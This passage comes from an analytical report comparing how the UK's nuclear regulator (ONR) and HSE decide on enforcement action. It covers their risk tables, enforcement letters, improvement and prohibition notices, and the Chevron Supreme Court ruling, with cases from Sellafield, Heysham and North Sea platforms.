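The distinction between weakened and absent controls therefore matters a great deal, but it is hard to make when an analysis is missing. Controls can count as absent if the dutyholder has not recognised that it needs them. A licensee that never thought of the cable fire cannot have recognised the need for controls against it, and the detectors may be there only because every room has them. Two inspectors could both follow the model and reach different decisions. One might give credit for the detectors and write a letter, while the other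 might treat the omission as decisive and serve a notice.

#### How much a vague standard matters

Suppose instead that the reactor is a new design and no published standard deals with its cable layout, so ONR's specialists have to rely on an interpretive standard. If the controls are weakened, the baseline is still an enforcement letter. If they are absent, it is still a notice or direction, though the table no longer includes an instruction to consider prosecution.

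Moving from an established to an interpretive standard never changes the baseline action in ONR's risk table, and only removes the prompt about prosecution at the extreme level. Moving from a defined to an established standard lowers the action at every level except extreme. If a regulation had specified a barrier that could withstand fire for an hour, the licensee with weakened controls would have faced a notice instead of a letter.

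This is awkward for goal-setting regulation, where most of the standards for judging safety cases are established or interpretive. Unless the risk is extreme, an inspector therefore starts from a milder response to a weak safety case than to a breach of a simple rule, even when both create the same risk. ONR considers this fair because a company has less excuse for breaking a rule that specifies exactly what to do.

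#### When the same defect counts as paperwork

The inspector might instead treat the omission of the fire as a failure of periodic review under LC 15, which ONR lists among the requirements that do not directly control risk. If the inspector graded the review "inadequate", the baseline would be an enforcement letter, because the standard is established. The state of the cable room would not affect this grade.

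That result can be too harsh or too lenient. If a good barrier separates the cables and the licensee forgot to describe it, the risk table would indicate no action, but the paperwork table would still give a letter. If the room has no protection, the risk table would give a notice and a prompt to consider prosecution, while the paperwork table would give only a letter.

HSE's rule is that where a breach involves both risk and paperwork, inspectors should decide on action principally by the risk. An inspector who carefully followed ONR's definition of a paperwork failure would also use the risk table for the unprotected cable room. But the 2024 issue listed an inadequate safety case as an example for the paperwork table, which could have encouraged inspectors to use that table instead. ONR has since dropped that example, although it still lists periodic review and the safety reports that major-hazard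 sites on land must submit.

### HSE's model

HSE's model follows much the same order. The inspector deals with any risk of serious injury, measures the shortfall, considers the standard, reads an initial enforcement expectation from a table and adjusts it for dutyholder and strategic factors. The methods differ mainly in how the inspector measures the shortfall.

#### Measuring the risk gap

The inspector describes the actual risk by its likelihood and consequence. To find the risk gap, they compare the actual risk with the benchmark risk, which is the level that would remain if the dutyholder complied with the law.

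HSE illustrates this with an unguarded metal bar rotating on a lathe. The actual risk is a probable serious injury. A proper guard would keep people away from the bar, so the benchmark is no likelihood of serious injury, and the gap is extreme. In another example, builders are laying a concrete floor at height and cannot fit edge protection. The actual risk is a possible serious injury. Safety nets would not make a fall less likely, but they would make the injury minor, so the benchmark is a possible minor injury.

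This method explicitly accounts for danger that the law tolerates. If a task would still be fairly dangerous after the employer had done everything required, the gap is smaller than the actual risk. ONR's matrix has no separate entry for this remaining risk and relies on the inspector to allow for it when grading the controls.

HSE has one gap table for accidents that would hurt one person or a few, and another for those that could cause many casualties. On the condensate platform, where a fire could trap much of the crew, an inspector would use the second. ONR has a single matrix that gives no extra weight to multiple deaths, so a failing that could kill one worker and one that could kill hundreds of people are both "serious". This is surprising for a nuclear regulator, although the baseline for an extreme risk is already a notice or direction in either case.

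#### The initial enforcement expectation

HSE's table for risks to health and safety has the same layout as ONR's:

| Risk gap | Defined standard | Established standard | Interpretive standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Improvement notice; consider prosecution | Improvement notice; consider prosecution | Improvement notice |
| Substantial | Improvement notice | Improvement notice | Letter |
| Moderate | Improvement notice | Letter | Letter |
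| Nominal | Verbal warning | Verbal warning | Verbal warning |

If there are several failings, the inspector works out a separate gap for each when deciding how to secure compliance, but looks at the combined risk when considering prosecution. The operator of a platform with a blocked escape route, a faulty alarm and an untested deluge system might therefore face three fairly modest demands for improvement and still be a candidate for prosecution.

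HSE's separate table for paperwork failures closely resembles ONR's. The main difference is that inadequate compliance with a defined standard leads to an improvement notice from HSE but an enforcement letter from ONR.

Offshore inspectors also turn the risk gap into a score. In the Offshore Major Accident Regulator's *The Offshore Thorough Review Process And Summaries Inspection Guide* (2019), an extreme gap in an operator's handling of safety case reviews scores 60, or "unacceptable". A substantial gap scores 50 and a moderate one 40, and either may lead to a notice or a letter. A nominal gap scores 30, or "broadly compliant", and leads to a letter or verbal warning. Fully compliant operators score 20 and exemplary ones 10. HSE uses the scores to plan its work, and generally inspects poor performers more often and in greater depth, even if they received only a letter.

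#### Dutyholder factors that work both ways

HSE's dutyholder factors can raise or lower the response, usually by one level. An improvement notice can become a letter if the company has a good record, or a notice and prosecution if its record is bad. HSE provides flowcharts for this, whereas ONR relies more on the inspector's judgement. But HSE warns that a moderating factor such as a good record should not affect the decision to prosecute when a high risk is combined with an extreme failure to meet a clear and well-known standard.

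The two regulators also treat actual harm differently. HSE inspectors measure the risk gap by the harm that could have happened, and consider actual harm only as a dutyholder factor. ONR includes actual harm in both the risk level and the dutyholder factors, so the same injury can count twice. This may rarely matter, because an injury that happened was usually foreseeable and would have counted as potential harm anyway.

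#### Permissioning

Unlike ONR's model, HSE's has a table for permissioning. The inspector compares what the dutyholder is doing with its permissioning document, such as a licence or an accepted safety case, and measures the risk that any departure creates:

| Risk gap | Contravention of the document | Irregularity |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Revocation, refusal or direction; consider prosecution | Amendment, refusal or variation; consider prosecution |
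| Substantial | Revocation, refusal or direction | Amendment, refusal or variation |
| Moderate | Amendment, refusal or variation | Amendment |
| Nominal | Amendment | Letter |
| None or negligible | Amendment | Letter or verbal warning |

An operator can comply fully with its document and still leave a risk gap. The table then suggests no action against the operator, but HSE notes that the document itself may need review. This could happen on the condensate platform if the operator followed an accepted case and nobody had noticed that it was incomplete. If the inspector could not deal with the danger through the document, they would use the ordinary risk table instead.

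HSE also lets inspectors calculate a risk gap for an activity that has not started, by using the potential risk. ONR does not, but under the 2018 version of its model, which Foy attached to the letter, inspectors assessing a proposal look for an "expectation gap", the difference between what the safety case demonstrates and what ONR expects it to demonstrate. The two ideas are similar because in each case the inspector compares the proposal with an acceptable standard.

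### Whether ONR's model is more lenient

The two main tables cover twelve combinations of risk and standard. ONR's response is milder than HSE's in six of them and stronger in none. The difference matters most for a substantial risk judged against an established standard, the combination that applied to the cable fire. ONR's baseline there is an enforcement letter, whereas HSE's is a legally binding improvement notice.

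The main tables already differed in this way in 2018, but Foy assured stakeholders in a letter that year that the new model would make enforcement neither stronger nor weaker. ONR had tested it on many past decisions, and the suggested action had "consistently been the same". The letter gives no details of the cases, so outsiders cannot check the result, but it could be true in two ways.

The same facts may receive a higher grade under ONR's risk matrix than under HSE's gap tables. Dutyholder factors can also offset the difference between the two regulators' starting points. Suppose that both regulators face a substantial risk and an established standard, so that HSE starts with an improvement notice and ONR with a letter. HSE can reduce its notice to a letter if the company has an excellent record, and ONR can raise its letter to a notice if the record is bad, although HSE might then add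 a prosecution. The difference is clearest for an average company, which would normally receive a notice from HSE but a letter from ONR.

ONR's lower starting point has some justification. ONR regulates a small number of sites and deals with them regularly, so its inspectors can usually check whether a letter has worked and escalate if it has not. An inspector who may not return to a workplace for years has more reason to make the first demand legally binding. The argument depends on ONR following up its letters and acting when a company fails to respond.

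### How much the models decide

Both regulators say that their models guide inspectors but do not dictate the result. HSE's public summary, *The Enforcement Management Model (EMM)*, tells businesses that the model is not a strict set of rules. ONR describes its own model as a simple framework that cannot capture every complexity. Each model is subordinate to the regulator's enforcement policy, so if a table indicates a letter but the policy lists the circumstances as grounds for prosecution, the inspector must consider prosecution.

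In a 2002 memo, HSE predicted that bereaved families might cite the model to demand a prosecution, and that defence lawyers might cite it in court to argue that a notice would have been enough. HSE advised inspectors to reply that the enforcement policy and the prosecutors' code govern the decision to prosecute. It also pointed out that notices and prosecutions serve different purposes, so a notice is not a lesser substitute for a prosecution.

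This flexibility is necessary, but it makes the models a weaker guarantee of consistency than their tables make them appear. The final lookup is mechanical, but it depends on grades that inspectors assign by judgement. In the cable example, changing one grade from "weakened" to "absent" turned a letter into a notice with possible prosecution. An inspector who had already decided to serve a notice could therefore choose the grades that produced one. In its additional guidance to *Enforcement decision*, HSE tells inspectors that they must never apply the model retrospectively to fit the action they have taken.

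Written records and review by managers are the main safeguards. HSE's *Enforcement decision* procedure requires a step-by-step record whenever the model is used formally. Formal use is mandatory for fatal accidents, major incidents and prosecutions, among other cases, and the line manager must state on the form whether they agree. These checks are internal. HSE regards the completed form as legally privileged and does not disclose it during legal proceedings. Anyone can read the tables, but a company or a victim's family cannot normally see how an inspector graded a particular case.

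#### Inconsistencies in ONR's text

ONR's guidance is also inconsistent in places where the wording could affect a decision, most noticeably on enforcement letters. ONR defines "formal enforcement" in the main text and glossary of Issue 5.6 as an enforcement letter or anything stronger, but states in an appendix that enforcement letters "do not constitute formal enforcement".

Whether letters count as formal enforcement matters because an inspector must complete a decision record whenever formal enforcement is a realistic possibility. If letters did not count, an inspector might send one without a record or a senior review. The rest of the guidance suggests that ONR does not intend this. According to the same appendix, the Head of Regulation should learn of the letter by reviewing the decision record, and the list of dutyholder factors includes letters among past formal enforcement. The sentence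 that contradicts this was not in the January 2024 issue, so it looks like a drafting mistake.

ONR's examples of consequences also overlap. An injury that prevents someone from doing their normal work for more than three days is an example of a significant consequence, but one that prevents it for more than seven days is an example of a minor consequence. An injury that prevents normal work for ten days fits both. If the controls were absent and the standard was established, grading the consequence as significant would lead to an enforcement letter, while grading it as minor would lead only to advice. An inspector would probably notice that the longer period cannot be less serious, but a model meant to guide less experienced staff should not depend on them noticing.

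## Securing corrections through advice, letters and improvement notices

When nobody is in immediate danger, an inspector usually lets the work continue and uses advice, an enforcement letter or an improvement notice to press the dutyholder to correct the fault. The dutyholder makes the correction, so the result depends on what the inspector asks for and whether anyone goes back to check.

### Advice and regulatory issues

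Nuclear inspectors constantly give advice, such as telling a site about good practice it may not know of. ONR records this routine advice but does not actively follow it up. Advice given as an enforcement action, the kind in the model's tables, is more deliberate. The inspector may give it orally or in writing, but must explain what the shortfall is and why it matters, and make sure the dutyholder has understood. If a dutyholder persistently fails to respond, ONR tells inspectors to consider looking for the underlying organisational problem, escalating, or both.

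ONR tracks more important shortfalls as "regulatory issues", which it grades from level 1, the most serious, to level 4. Every enforcement letter and notice must have a regulatory issue attached, and for a notice the issue must be level 1 or 2. An inspector can also raise a regulatory issue without issuing either.

ONR's *Heysham 1* (2026) describes a departure from a safety case. The reheater inlet tubeplate, part of the station's boiler system, does not meet the usual limits for preventing ratcheting, the gradual deformation of metal under repeated loads. EDF's safety case relies on inspections to keep the resulting risk ALARP. The inspector judged that EDF's inspections did not satisfy this requirement, raised a regulatory issue and planned to assess the response in a separate report. That was a mild reaction, given that the inspections were supposed to compensate for a known weakness.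 It may still have been proportionate, since the inspector found no other exception to compliance on structural integrity.

A regulatory issue can also stay open through a long engineering project. ONR has a level 1 issue about packages of nuclear material that came from Dounreay, in northern Scotland, to Sellafield, the large site in Cumbria where Sellafield Ltd stores nuclear material and cleans up old plants. ONR (2026) reported that by March 2026 Sellafield Ltd could move two thirds of the packages into a store that meets modern standards. It had moved about 35% of those, or less than a quarter of the total, and was still reviewing its strategy for the remaining third. No letter or notice could have put the missing equipment in place much sooner, so it makes sense for ONR to track the work and keep pressing the company.

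### Enforcement letters

In the earlier example of the missing cable fire, ONR's model led to an enforcement letter. The inspector would first discuss the contents with the licensee so that the letter did not come as a surprise. The letter would cite the legal duty, LC 23, explain why a fire that could disable both cooling pumps is a problem, give a date by which ONR expected compliance, and say what reply ONR wanted.

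ONR wants these letters to reach managers who have the authority to fix the problem, because compliance often takes money and staff. The inspector also copies in the workers' safety representatives and informs other interested regulators. ONR normally publishes its notices unless security prevents it, but its guidance does not list letters among the decisions ONR publishes. A company therefore faces less public pressure from a letter than from a notice, although ONR often mentions letters in its reports to local stakeholder groups.

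#### The Sellafield letters

One of two recent letters to Sellafield Ltd concerned maintenance in the buildings that hold special nuclear materials, such as plutonium. Between January 2023 and January 2026, ONR rated four inspections there amber ("seek improvements") under LC 28, the condition on examination, inspection, maintenance and testing. ONR concluded that the company was implementing its arrangements poorly. The letter covered the latest findings and the three-year trend, and ONR opened a level 3 regulatory issue to monitor the correction.

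The failings were not universal. In the six months to March 2026, ONR rated LC 28 compliance green in the northern group of these buildings and amber in the southern group. Someone who saw only one of these ratings could have taken it for a local matter. The letter was useful because it made the company answer for the pattern, though the pattern had lasted three years by then.

The other letter, sent in January 2026, concerned learning from "high-potential events", which are incidents or near misses that caused no serious harm but could have done so in slightly different circumstances. ONR's *Sellafield* describes the December 2025 inspection that led to the letter. The inspector sampled four such events and found that Sellafield Ltd had investigated only two of them, and only one by a method suitable for finding root causes. Neither investigation led to action on causes that might affect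 the whole company. The company had no established way to identify high-potential events in nuclear and radiological safety, and staff routinely departed from its recommendations for grading incident reports because they were unworkable.

The inspector gave three amber ratings but was satisfied that the failings did not materially increase the risk to workers or the public at the time. This probably explains why ONR sent a letter instead of serving a notice. The long-term effect could still be serious, because a company that does not investigate near misses properly loses one of the few ways to discover that an assumption in its safety case is wrong before somebody gets hurt.

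#### "Holding to account" meetings

ONR can reinforce an enforcement action by calling a "holding to account" meeting, which is not itself enforcement. The Head of Regulation meets someone who can speak for the company and controls the money or staff needed for the correction. That person has to explain what happened, what the company has learned and why it will not happen again. For a nuclear site, those at the meeting also consider the opinion of the company's internal regulator, a team that checks safety independently of the managers who run the plant. ONR then explains how it will regulate the matter in future and what will happen if the company does not act.

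Such a meeting makes it hard for senior managers to claim later that they did not know about the problem. But ONR mostly gets a commitment, and inspectors still have to find out whether the company keeps it.

### Improvement notices

An inspector may serve an improvement notice on a dutyholder that the inspector believes is breaking the law, or has broken it in circumstances that make the breach likely to continue or recur. HSE and ONR inspectors both have this power under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, and ONR has a parallel power under the Energy Act 2013. A single lapse that the dutyholder has already corrected and is unlikely to repeat would not meet the test, however serious. A missing analysis in a safety case meets it fairly easily, because the breach continues until the dutyholder supplies the analysis.

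ONR can also use a notice to enforce a licence condition (LC). In January 2026, ONR (2026) announced a notice against EDF under LC 28. Two technicians at Hartlepool had disconnected a joint and released hydraulic oil under pressure, and ONR found that EDF had not given them the information they needed to work safely. EDF had until 17 April to comply. ONR should also be able to use a notice for a breach of LC 23, which requires an adequate safety case.

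#### Serving the notice

As with a letter, the inspector discusses the notice's contents with the dutyholder before issuing it. The notice normally has a schedule listing what the dutyholder should do to comply, and ONR expects inspectors to have a good reason for leaving it out. A covering letter explains the circumstances, the standard the law requires, how far the dutyholder falls short of it and how long it has to put things right. In July 2025, for example, ONR (2025) sent a covering letter with a fire safety notice to Nuclear Restoration Services, a company that decommissions old nuclear sites. The inspector explained that the enforcement model had led to the notice, listed the action required and asked for a written reply by 30 September.

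The inspector serves the notice on a director or a suitable senior manager, often by email, and asks that person to acknowledge it. If the recipient acknowledges receiving it, the company cannot later escape the notice because of a mistake in how the inspector sent it.

#### Appeals

A company has 21 days to appeal against a notice to an employment tribunal, though appeals against notices under fire safety law go to a magistrates' court in England and Wales. At the hearing, the inspector who served the notice explains why, gives evidence and may cross-examine the company's witnesses. ONR tells inspectors to prepare an opening statement covering the main reasons for the notice and the legal requirements behind it.

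An appeal suspends an improvement notice until the tribunal decides the case or the company withdraws it. A company that expects to lose could therefore appeal to gain time. The delay could be long if ONR is also prosecuting, because ONR tells inspectors to consider asking the tribunal to pause the appeal until the criminal case ends. The company's underlying legal duty still applies in the meantime. If the delay would expose people to a risk of serious injury, the inspector can serve a prohibition notice, which an appeal does not automatically suspend.

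#### Extension, closure and non-compliance

If the dutyholder needs more time, it should ask well before the deadline. The inspector has to decide whether the need is "genuine and justified" and discuss it with the Head of Regulation. An inspector who sees that the work is running late may encourage the dutyholder to consider asking for an extension. Inspectors can withdraw a notice, but this is unusual and normally happens only when the notice contains a significant error.

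The dutyholder must collect evidence that it has complied with the notice. The inspector reviews this evidence and may visit the site, preferably close to the deadline but early enough to extend the notice if the work is unfinished. The inspector closes the notice in writing once satisfied that the dutyholder has complied. A dutyholder that fails to comply by the deadline commits an offence, even if nobody has been hurt, and ONR would normally consider prosecution.

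The time taken to comply with an improvement notice varies greatly. In May 2025, after parts of a tower crane failed, ONR served a notice on the company building Hinkley Point C, and ONR's *NNB Generation Company (HPC) Ltd complies with Improvement Notice* (2025) confirmed compliance in July. Sellafield Ltd took from January to June 2025 to satisfy a notice about an inadequately secured railway wagon that had rolled about 60 metres into another, according to ONR's *Sellafield Limited complies with improvement notice* (2025). At Dounreay, ONR served a notice in February 2024 about the storage of alkali metals, which can react violently with water. ONR's *Nuclear Restoration Services complies with improvement notice* (2025) announced compliance in June 2025, after inspectors had visited twice to check.

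### A notice from start to finish: Heysham 1

A steam valve burst at Heysham 1 on 23 December 2023. On 23 January 2024, ONR served a notice for breaches of the duty to maintain pressure systems and the general duty to protect employees. It sent an enforcement letter with the notice, so a company can receive both measures for the same failure. The notice is unusually well documented because ONR (2026) released the papers in response to a freedom of information request.

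The valve's manufacturer had advised on changing the pitch of a screw thread on the valve's spindle. The schedule to the notice (ONR, 2024) required EDF to consider that advice properly and, where necessary, apply it to every valve of the same or a similar design. EDF also had to ensure that these valves were made of the correct material and had no other significant defects, and to deal with any other advice from the supplier. The schedule allowed EDF to remedy the breaches by "any other equally effective means" instead, which kept the notice consistent with goal-setting regulation.

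EDF Energy's reply of 26 March, *Completion of works associated with ONR Improvement Notice ref. ONR-IN-23-004* (2024), covered each item in the schedule. EDF had fitted new spindle assemblies to the relevant steam valves on all the boilers of both reactors. EDF and a manufacturer had each reviewed 55 old technical instructions and found none that EDF had missed. EDF had not replaced the similar valves that handle feedwater, because conditions there cause little wear and the old design has a large margin of strength. It set out this argument in the safety case for returning the reactors to service.

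ONR closed the notice and the level 2 regulatory issue attached to it on 25 April (ONR, 2024). The inspector had walked round the plant, sampled the physical work and the records, and talked to station staff and the internal regulator. ONR said that EDF still had to complete wider improvements and meet the commitments in its safety case, which inspectors would monitor during routine work. A notice can therefore be closed once the dutyholder has remedied the breach in it, even if the dutyholder has not finished everything it promised to do after the accident. The notice's deadline, and the threat of prosecution for missing it, then no longer apply to the outstanding promises.

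### Notices that bear on the safety case

Many recent ONR notices concern ordinary workplace hazards. In June 2026, ONR (2026) served one on Sellafield Ltd over its supervision of contractors, after steel ropes fell from an overhead crane in April 2025. *Improvement notice following worker fall from height at nuclear site* (ONR, 2026) describes another, served after an electrician fell from portable steps at Torness. Neither incident threatened nuclear safety.

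Offshore notices more often concern major accidents, the main subject of a safety case. Even so, the inspector may rely on a different legal duty, as in Apache's 2024 notice. British Safety Council's *HSE urges offshore oil and gas firms to focus more on safety* quotes HSE's finding that the company had "failed to take appropriate measures with a view to preventing fire and explosion". The problem arose on the Forties Delta platform when workers used the pig launcher, a chamber for putting cleaning or inspection devices into the main oil pipeline. A mistake could release oil or gas, so HSE wanted the company to analyse the task for human error.

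Apache received the notice on 9 May and, according to HSM, had until 9 November to comply. It did not appeal. The company told STV News (*Major accident warning after offshore firm failings in explosion plan*) that it was already updating its procedures and carrying out the analysis when the notice arrived. That may be true, but HSE had found that other companies' programmes of this kind often lacked sustained commitment and progress, and a notice sets a date by which the company must finish the work.

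HSE relied on similar grounds in May 2025 after a gas release on Shell's Penguins, a floating production vessel that had started operating only in February. Baker (2025) reported in *‘Unsuitable design’ blamed for gas release at Shell’s new North Sea facility* that the vessel's vent system sent liquids from a drum into open drains. About 95 kg of gas escaped. HSE gave Shell until 30 November to comply.

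HSE had inspected Penguins in July 2024 but had not looked at the drum. Shell had submitted a safety case before production, as every operator must, but Baker notes that safety cases do not include risk assessments for individual components of this kind. The regulator can therefore accept a safety case and later find that the plant's design is dangerous. A notice about the plant is then more useful than one about the safety case, because HSE does not have to show that the safety case was deficient.

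### How corrections fail

#### Advice without effect

At THORP, a former reprocessing plant at Sellafield, ONR found in January 2026 that the company had not completed maintenance it had promised after an earlier inspection. ONR rated LC 28 amber and opened a level 3 regulatory issue to make sure the company did the work. Inspectors caught the lapse by going back, but the company's promise had not been enough to get the work done, and the new measure was still not legally binding.

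Companies also fail to act on advice from their own specialists. The Chemical Engineer's *Shell advised to change 'unsuitable' North Sea platform design* (2026) quotes a source close to the Penguins design team as saying that a 2018 hazard study had explicitly recommended changing the open drains. Shell did not deny it. If the source is right, the company had the correct advice more than six years before the gas release and did not need HSE to discover the hazard. An inspector who had asked to see what became of the study's recommendations might have found the fault without examining the drum.

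A notice may correct one fault without changing the habit that caused it. *Valaris receives tenth UK safety warning in five years* (Baker, June 2026) reports that the drilling contractor Valaris has received, through a subsidiary, repeated notices on the same subjects. Four concerned lifting operations and two unsecured gratings. A worker fell to his death through an insecure deck grating on one of its rigs in 2023. Another died on the same rig in November 2025 after stepping where someone had removed the grating for cleaning. Because the immediate causes differed, securing every grating after the first death would not necessarily have prevented the second. A remedy aimed at how the rig controlled openings in its decks might have been more likely to prevent it.

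#### Deadlines that move

In June 2026, ONR served improvement notices on two contractors at Hinkley Point C, Bouygues and Laing O'Rourke, after a panel used for moulding concrete fell about 29 metres and a worker was seriously injured. By August it had extended both notices, according to ONR's *Extension of two improvement notices after Hinkley Point C incident* (2026). An extension can be sensible because a company that rushes to meet a deadline may do the work badly, but it also lets the company miss the original deadline without committing an offence.

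The Penguins deadline seems to have slipped too. Adura, which took over the vessel from Shell, said it inherited the corrective actions in December 2025, after the 30 November deadline, and had since completed them. HSE's public website no longer shows the notice, so outsiders cannot tell exactly when Adura complied.

The risk continues while the deadline moves, as it did at Piper Bravo, the platform that replaced Piper Alpha. In June 2025, HSE warned its operator, Neo Next, that some valves could no longer be relied on to prevent a major accident and that others closed too slowly. The company also had no defined standards for how fast such valves should close on any of its offshore installations. In January 2026, an emergency shutdown valve on the oil export pipeline failed to close fully, and Neo Next stopped production voluntarily. HSE then served a third notice, with a deadline of 13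 July. Baker's *Piper Bravo remains in shutdown as operator receives third warning* reports that all three notices were still in force in April. The earlier notices had identified the right kind of problem but had not yet secured reliable valves.

#### A good document and a bad plant

A regulator that reviews only documents can miss a correction that was never carried out. Marathon Oil's 2014 strategy for finding corrosion under pipe insulation recommended removing the insulation at least every 12 years to inspect the metal. On the Brae Alpha platform, however, the company had not removed the insulation from one high-pressure gas pipe since 1983, and the pipe failed. OE's *The need for inspection* (2016) reported that HSE served an improvement notice.

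The notice to Petrofac of 19 December 2019, *Details for Enforcement Notice No. 33/2019*, concerned the same kind of gap. The company had not put its major accident policy into practice on the rig, so rewriting the policy would not have fixed the problem.

Independent verification should catch this, but it can become a check on paperwork. HSE (2025) lists common offshore failings, including verifiers who only confirm that the operator has carried out its own checks, without establishing that safety-critical equipment is in good condition. It also lists failure to follow the safety case, particularly late in an installation's life. Sometimes the verification is not done. Energy Voice (2018) reported that HSE served a notice on Apache in May 2018 because the company had not completed all the appropriate verification of its wells on Beryl Alpha since November 2014. HSE gave Apache until 6 July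 to correct this.

Inspectors can reduce this risk by wording the schedule carefully. In the cable-fire example, a licensee could satisfy a demand to "include the fire in the safety case" by writing a few pages and leaving the cables where they are. If the schedule requires that one fire cannot disable both pumps, the licensee has to move the cables, build a barrier or find something equally effective. The Heysham schedule was worded this way, and the inspector closed that notice only after looking at the valves.

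## Stopping work by notice, direction or refusal of permission

An improvement notice lets work continue while the dutyholder corrects the fault. If continuing would be too dangerous, an inspector can prohibit the activity, or ONR can direct a nuclear licensee to shut the plant down. A regulator can also withhold a permission the dutyholder needs to start or restart. Offshore, dutyholders must by law suspend an activity themselves if they cannot otherwise control a sharp rise in the risk of a major accident.

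### Prohibition notices

Under section 22 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an inspector may serve a prohibition notice if, in their opinion, an activity involves or will involve a risk of serious personal injury. The UK Supreme Court's *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Limited* (2018) explains how the power works. Unlike an improvement notice, a prohibition notice does not require the inspector to believe that anyone has broken the law. The inspector can also serve it before the activity starts, for example when a crew is about to enter a tank of toxic gas.

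The inspector must specify what creates the risk, and the dutyholder may not carry on the activity until it has put that right. The ban takes effect immediately or after a period the inspector sets. An inspector can withdraw a deferred notice before it takes effect, but the Act contains no power to withdraw an immediate one. Only a tribunal can cancel the notice, even after the dutyholder has removed the danger.

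An appeal does not suspend a prohibition notice unless the tribunal orders it, so the company normally has to stop work before its appeal is heard. Defying the notice is an offence even if the tribunal later cancels it. HSE lists notices on a public database after allowing time for an appeal, and a listing can damage a company's reputation and its chances of winning contracts. According to the inspector in the Chevron case, companies very commonly appeal to stay off the database.

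The injury test limits how an inspector can use this power against a poor safety case. On the imaginary condensate platform, an inspector who saw that a pump fire would reach unprotected escape stairs could reasonably prohibit use of the pump. An inspector who found only that the operator's fire analysis was unconvincing would have more difficulty, because they must form an opinion about the danger, not just the quality of the analysis.

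### Acting on incomplete evidence: the Chevron case

In April 2013, an HSE inspector and three specialist colleagues visited a Chevron installation in the North Sea, which Compass Chambers' *HM Inspector of Health & Safety v Chevron North Sea Limited* (2018) identifies as the Captain floating production vessel. People reached it mainly by helicopter. The steel gratings and stair treads leading to the helideck had corroded, and one inspector struck a panel with a fire axe to test how badly. The lead inspector concluded that people could fall through the metal and that the corrosion compromised safe evacuation, so he served a prohibition notice.

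Chevron appealed in May. In July it removed the metalwork and sent it for testing, and an expert reported the results in March 2014. Every piece passed the British Standard strength test except the panel that the inspector had hit with the axe, which might well have passed if he had not hit it. The expert found no risk of anyone falling through the rest.

The inspector could not have known these results when he served the notice, so he argued that the tribunal should ignore them. The tribunal said it would have upheld the notice, with some modifications, on the information available in April 2013. But it took the test results into account, found that there had been no risk of serious injury, and cancelled the notice.

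Scotland's Court of Session agreed with the cancellation, but the Court of Appeal in England had taken the opposite view of the law in 2015, in a case about the company Rotary Yorkshire. Lord Justice Laws had reasoned that inspectors act to prevent injury in a possible emergency, so a tribunal should ask whether the facts that the inspector knew, or ought to have known, justified the notice. If the tribunal went beyond those facts, he reasoned, it might seem to question a notice that the inspector had a duty to serve. The Scottish judges replied that many appeals on the facts are meant to show that the original decision-maker had the facts wrong.

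The Supreme Court unanimously agreed with the Scottish judges on 8 February 2018. Lady Black, who gave the judgment, pointed out that the company appeals against the notice, not the inspector's opinion. The tribunal has to decide whether the risk existed when the inspector served the notice, and it may use any relevant evidence, including evidence that emerged later. Under the narrower rule, she added, a company could prove that its stairs had always been sound and still be subject to the ban, because nobody can withdraw an immediate notice. It might even have to make unnecessary repairs before restarting work.

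The later evidence must still concern the conditions at the time of the notice. If Chevron had fitted new treads in May, tests on them would not have shown that the old ones were safe.

#### What the ruling means for inspectors

An inspector who is unsure can serve a notice based on an honest opinion formed from the available evidence. If a tribunal later cancels the notice, it is not necessarily criticising the decision to serve it. Lady Black acknowledged that inspectors often have to decide urgently and without full information. She thought they might even feel less inhibited about serving a notice because an appeal can correct a mistake.

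HSE's side had warned that allowing later evidence would make appeals slower and more expensive. The court replied that a company under a continuing ban has good reason to prepare its case quickly. That is generally true, but the warning had some basis, because the expert report in the Chevron case arrived about ten months after the appeal began.

The ruling also gives inspectors a reason to preserve evidence, because later tests can support a notice as well as undermine it. The axe blow made it impossible to establish whether one panel had been safe. If there is time, it would be better to photograph the metal, stop people using it and have it properly tested.

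The ruling makes a prohibition notice an awkward remedy for a safety case that is merely unproven. If an inspector stops a plant mainly because the operator cannot show that it is safe, the operator could do the missing analysis during the appeal, show that there was never a serious risk and have the notice cancelled. The inspector would at least have prompted the analysis, but a regulator that wants evidence of safety before work goes ahead needs a power that does not depend on proving danger.

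### Directions to shut down

LC 31(1) lets ONR direct a nuclear licensee to shut down any plant, operation or process on its site within a period ONR sets. The condition is meant for matters of major or immediate safety importance, but its wording does not require a risk of serious personal injury. ONR could therefore use it where the harm is less direct, for example if a licensee could no longer justify the cooling arrangements for a store. As with a notice, ONR expects inspectors to discuss a direction with the licensee first and to track the response through a regulatory issue.

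Some nuclear sites are also subject to the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations, which cover large quantities of dangerous substances. At these sites, ONR, acting with the environmental regulator, can also prohibit an operation that is "seriously deficient" in preventing major accidents. This test is closer to what a safety case covers than the injury test is.

The offshore competent authority can ban operations on the basis of the safety case itself. Regulation 26 of *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* applies when the authority notifies a dutyholder that it considers the measures proposed in its safety case insufficient to prevent a major accident or limit its consequences as the law requires. The dutyholder must then not operate the installation until the authority changes its mind. The authority has similar powers over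 drilling and other well operations, and over combined operations, in which two or more installations work together.

Suspending an accepted safety case takes longer. The authority must first direct the dutyholder to revise the case and allow at least 28 days for this. It can suspend the case only if it then rejects the revision, and it must explain why. The installation cannot operate during the suspension. This procedure suits a prolonged dispute over a safety case, but would be of little use in an emergency such as a gas leak.

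#### The offshore duty to stop

An offshore dutyholder should not wait for any of these orders. Regulation 29 requires both the dutyholder and the company responsible for a well to control a significant increase in major accident risk. The people running an installation will often notice a failed valve or rising pressure before a regulator could, so they can stop sooner. Neo Next halted production at Piper Bravo before HSE served the third notice.

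The weakness of the duty is that the company decides whether the risk has risen enough to justify stopping and when it is safe to resume, even though it loses income while stopped. The requirement to notify the authority within 24 hours provides some check, but only if the company has recognised the danger and acted on it.

### Withholding permission

Where a company needs permission for an activity, it has to show that the activity is safe before it can begin, and the regulator can refuse permission without showing that it is dangerous. Offshore, for example, a company is not allowed to start a well operation if the authority objects to its plans.

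Nuclear licensees need permission repeatedly, because their reactors have to shut down periodically for inspection and maintenance. Under ONR's *LC30*, ONR can require a licensee to get its consent before restarting a plant after such a shutdown. A licensee may also need ONR's agreement under LC 22 to change a plant's safety case. ONR can therefore keep a reactor shut without issuing a notice or direction, and sometimes without formally refusing permission, because the licensee may realise that its argument is not ready and delay its request.

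### Hunterston B

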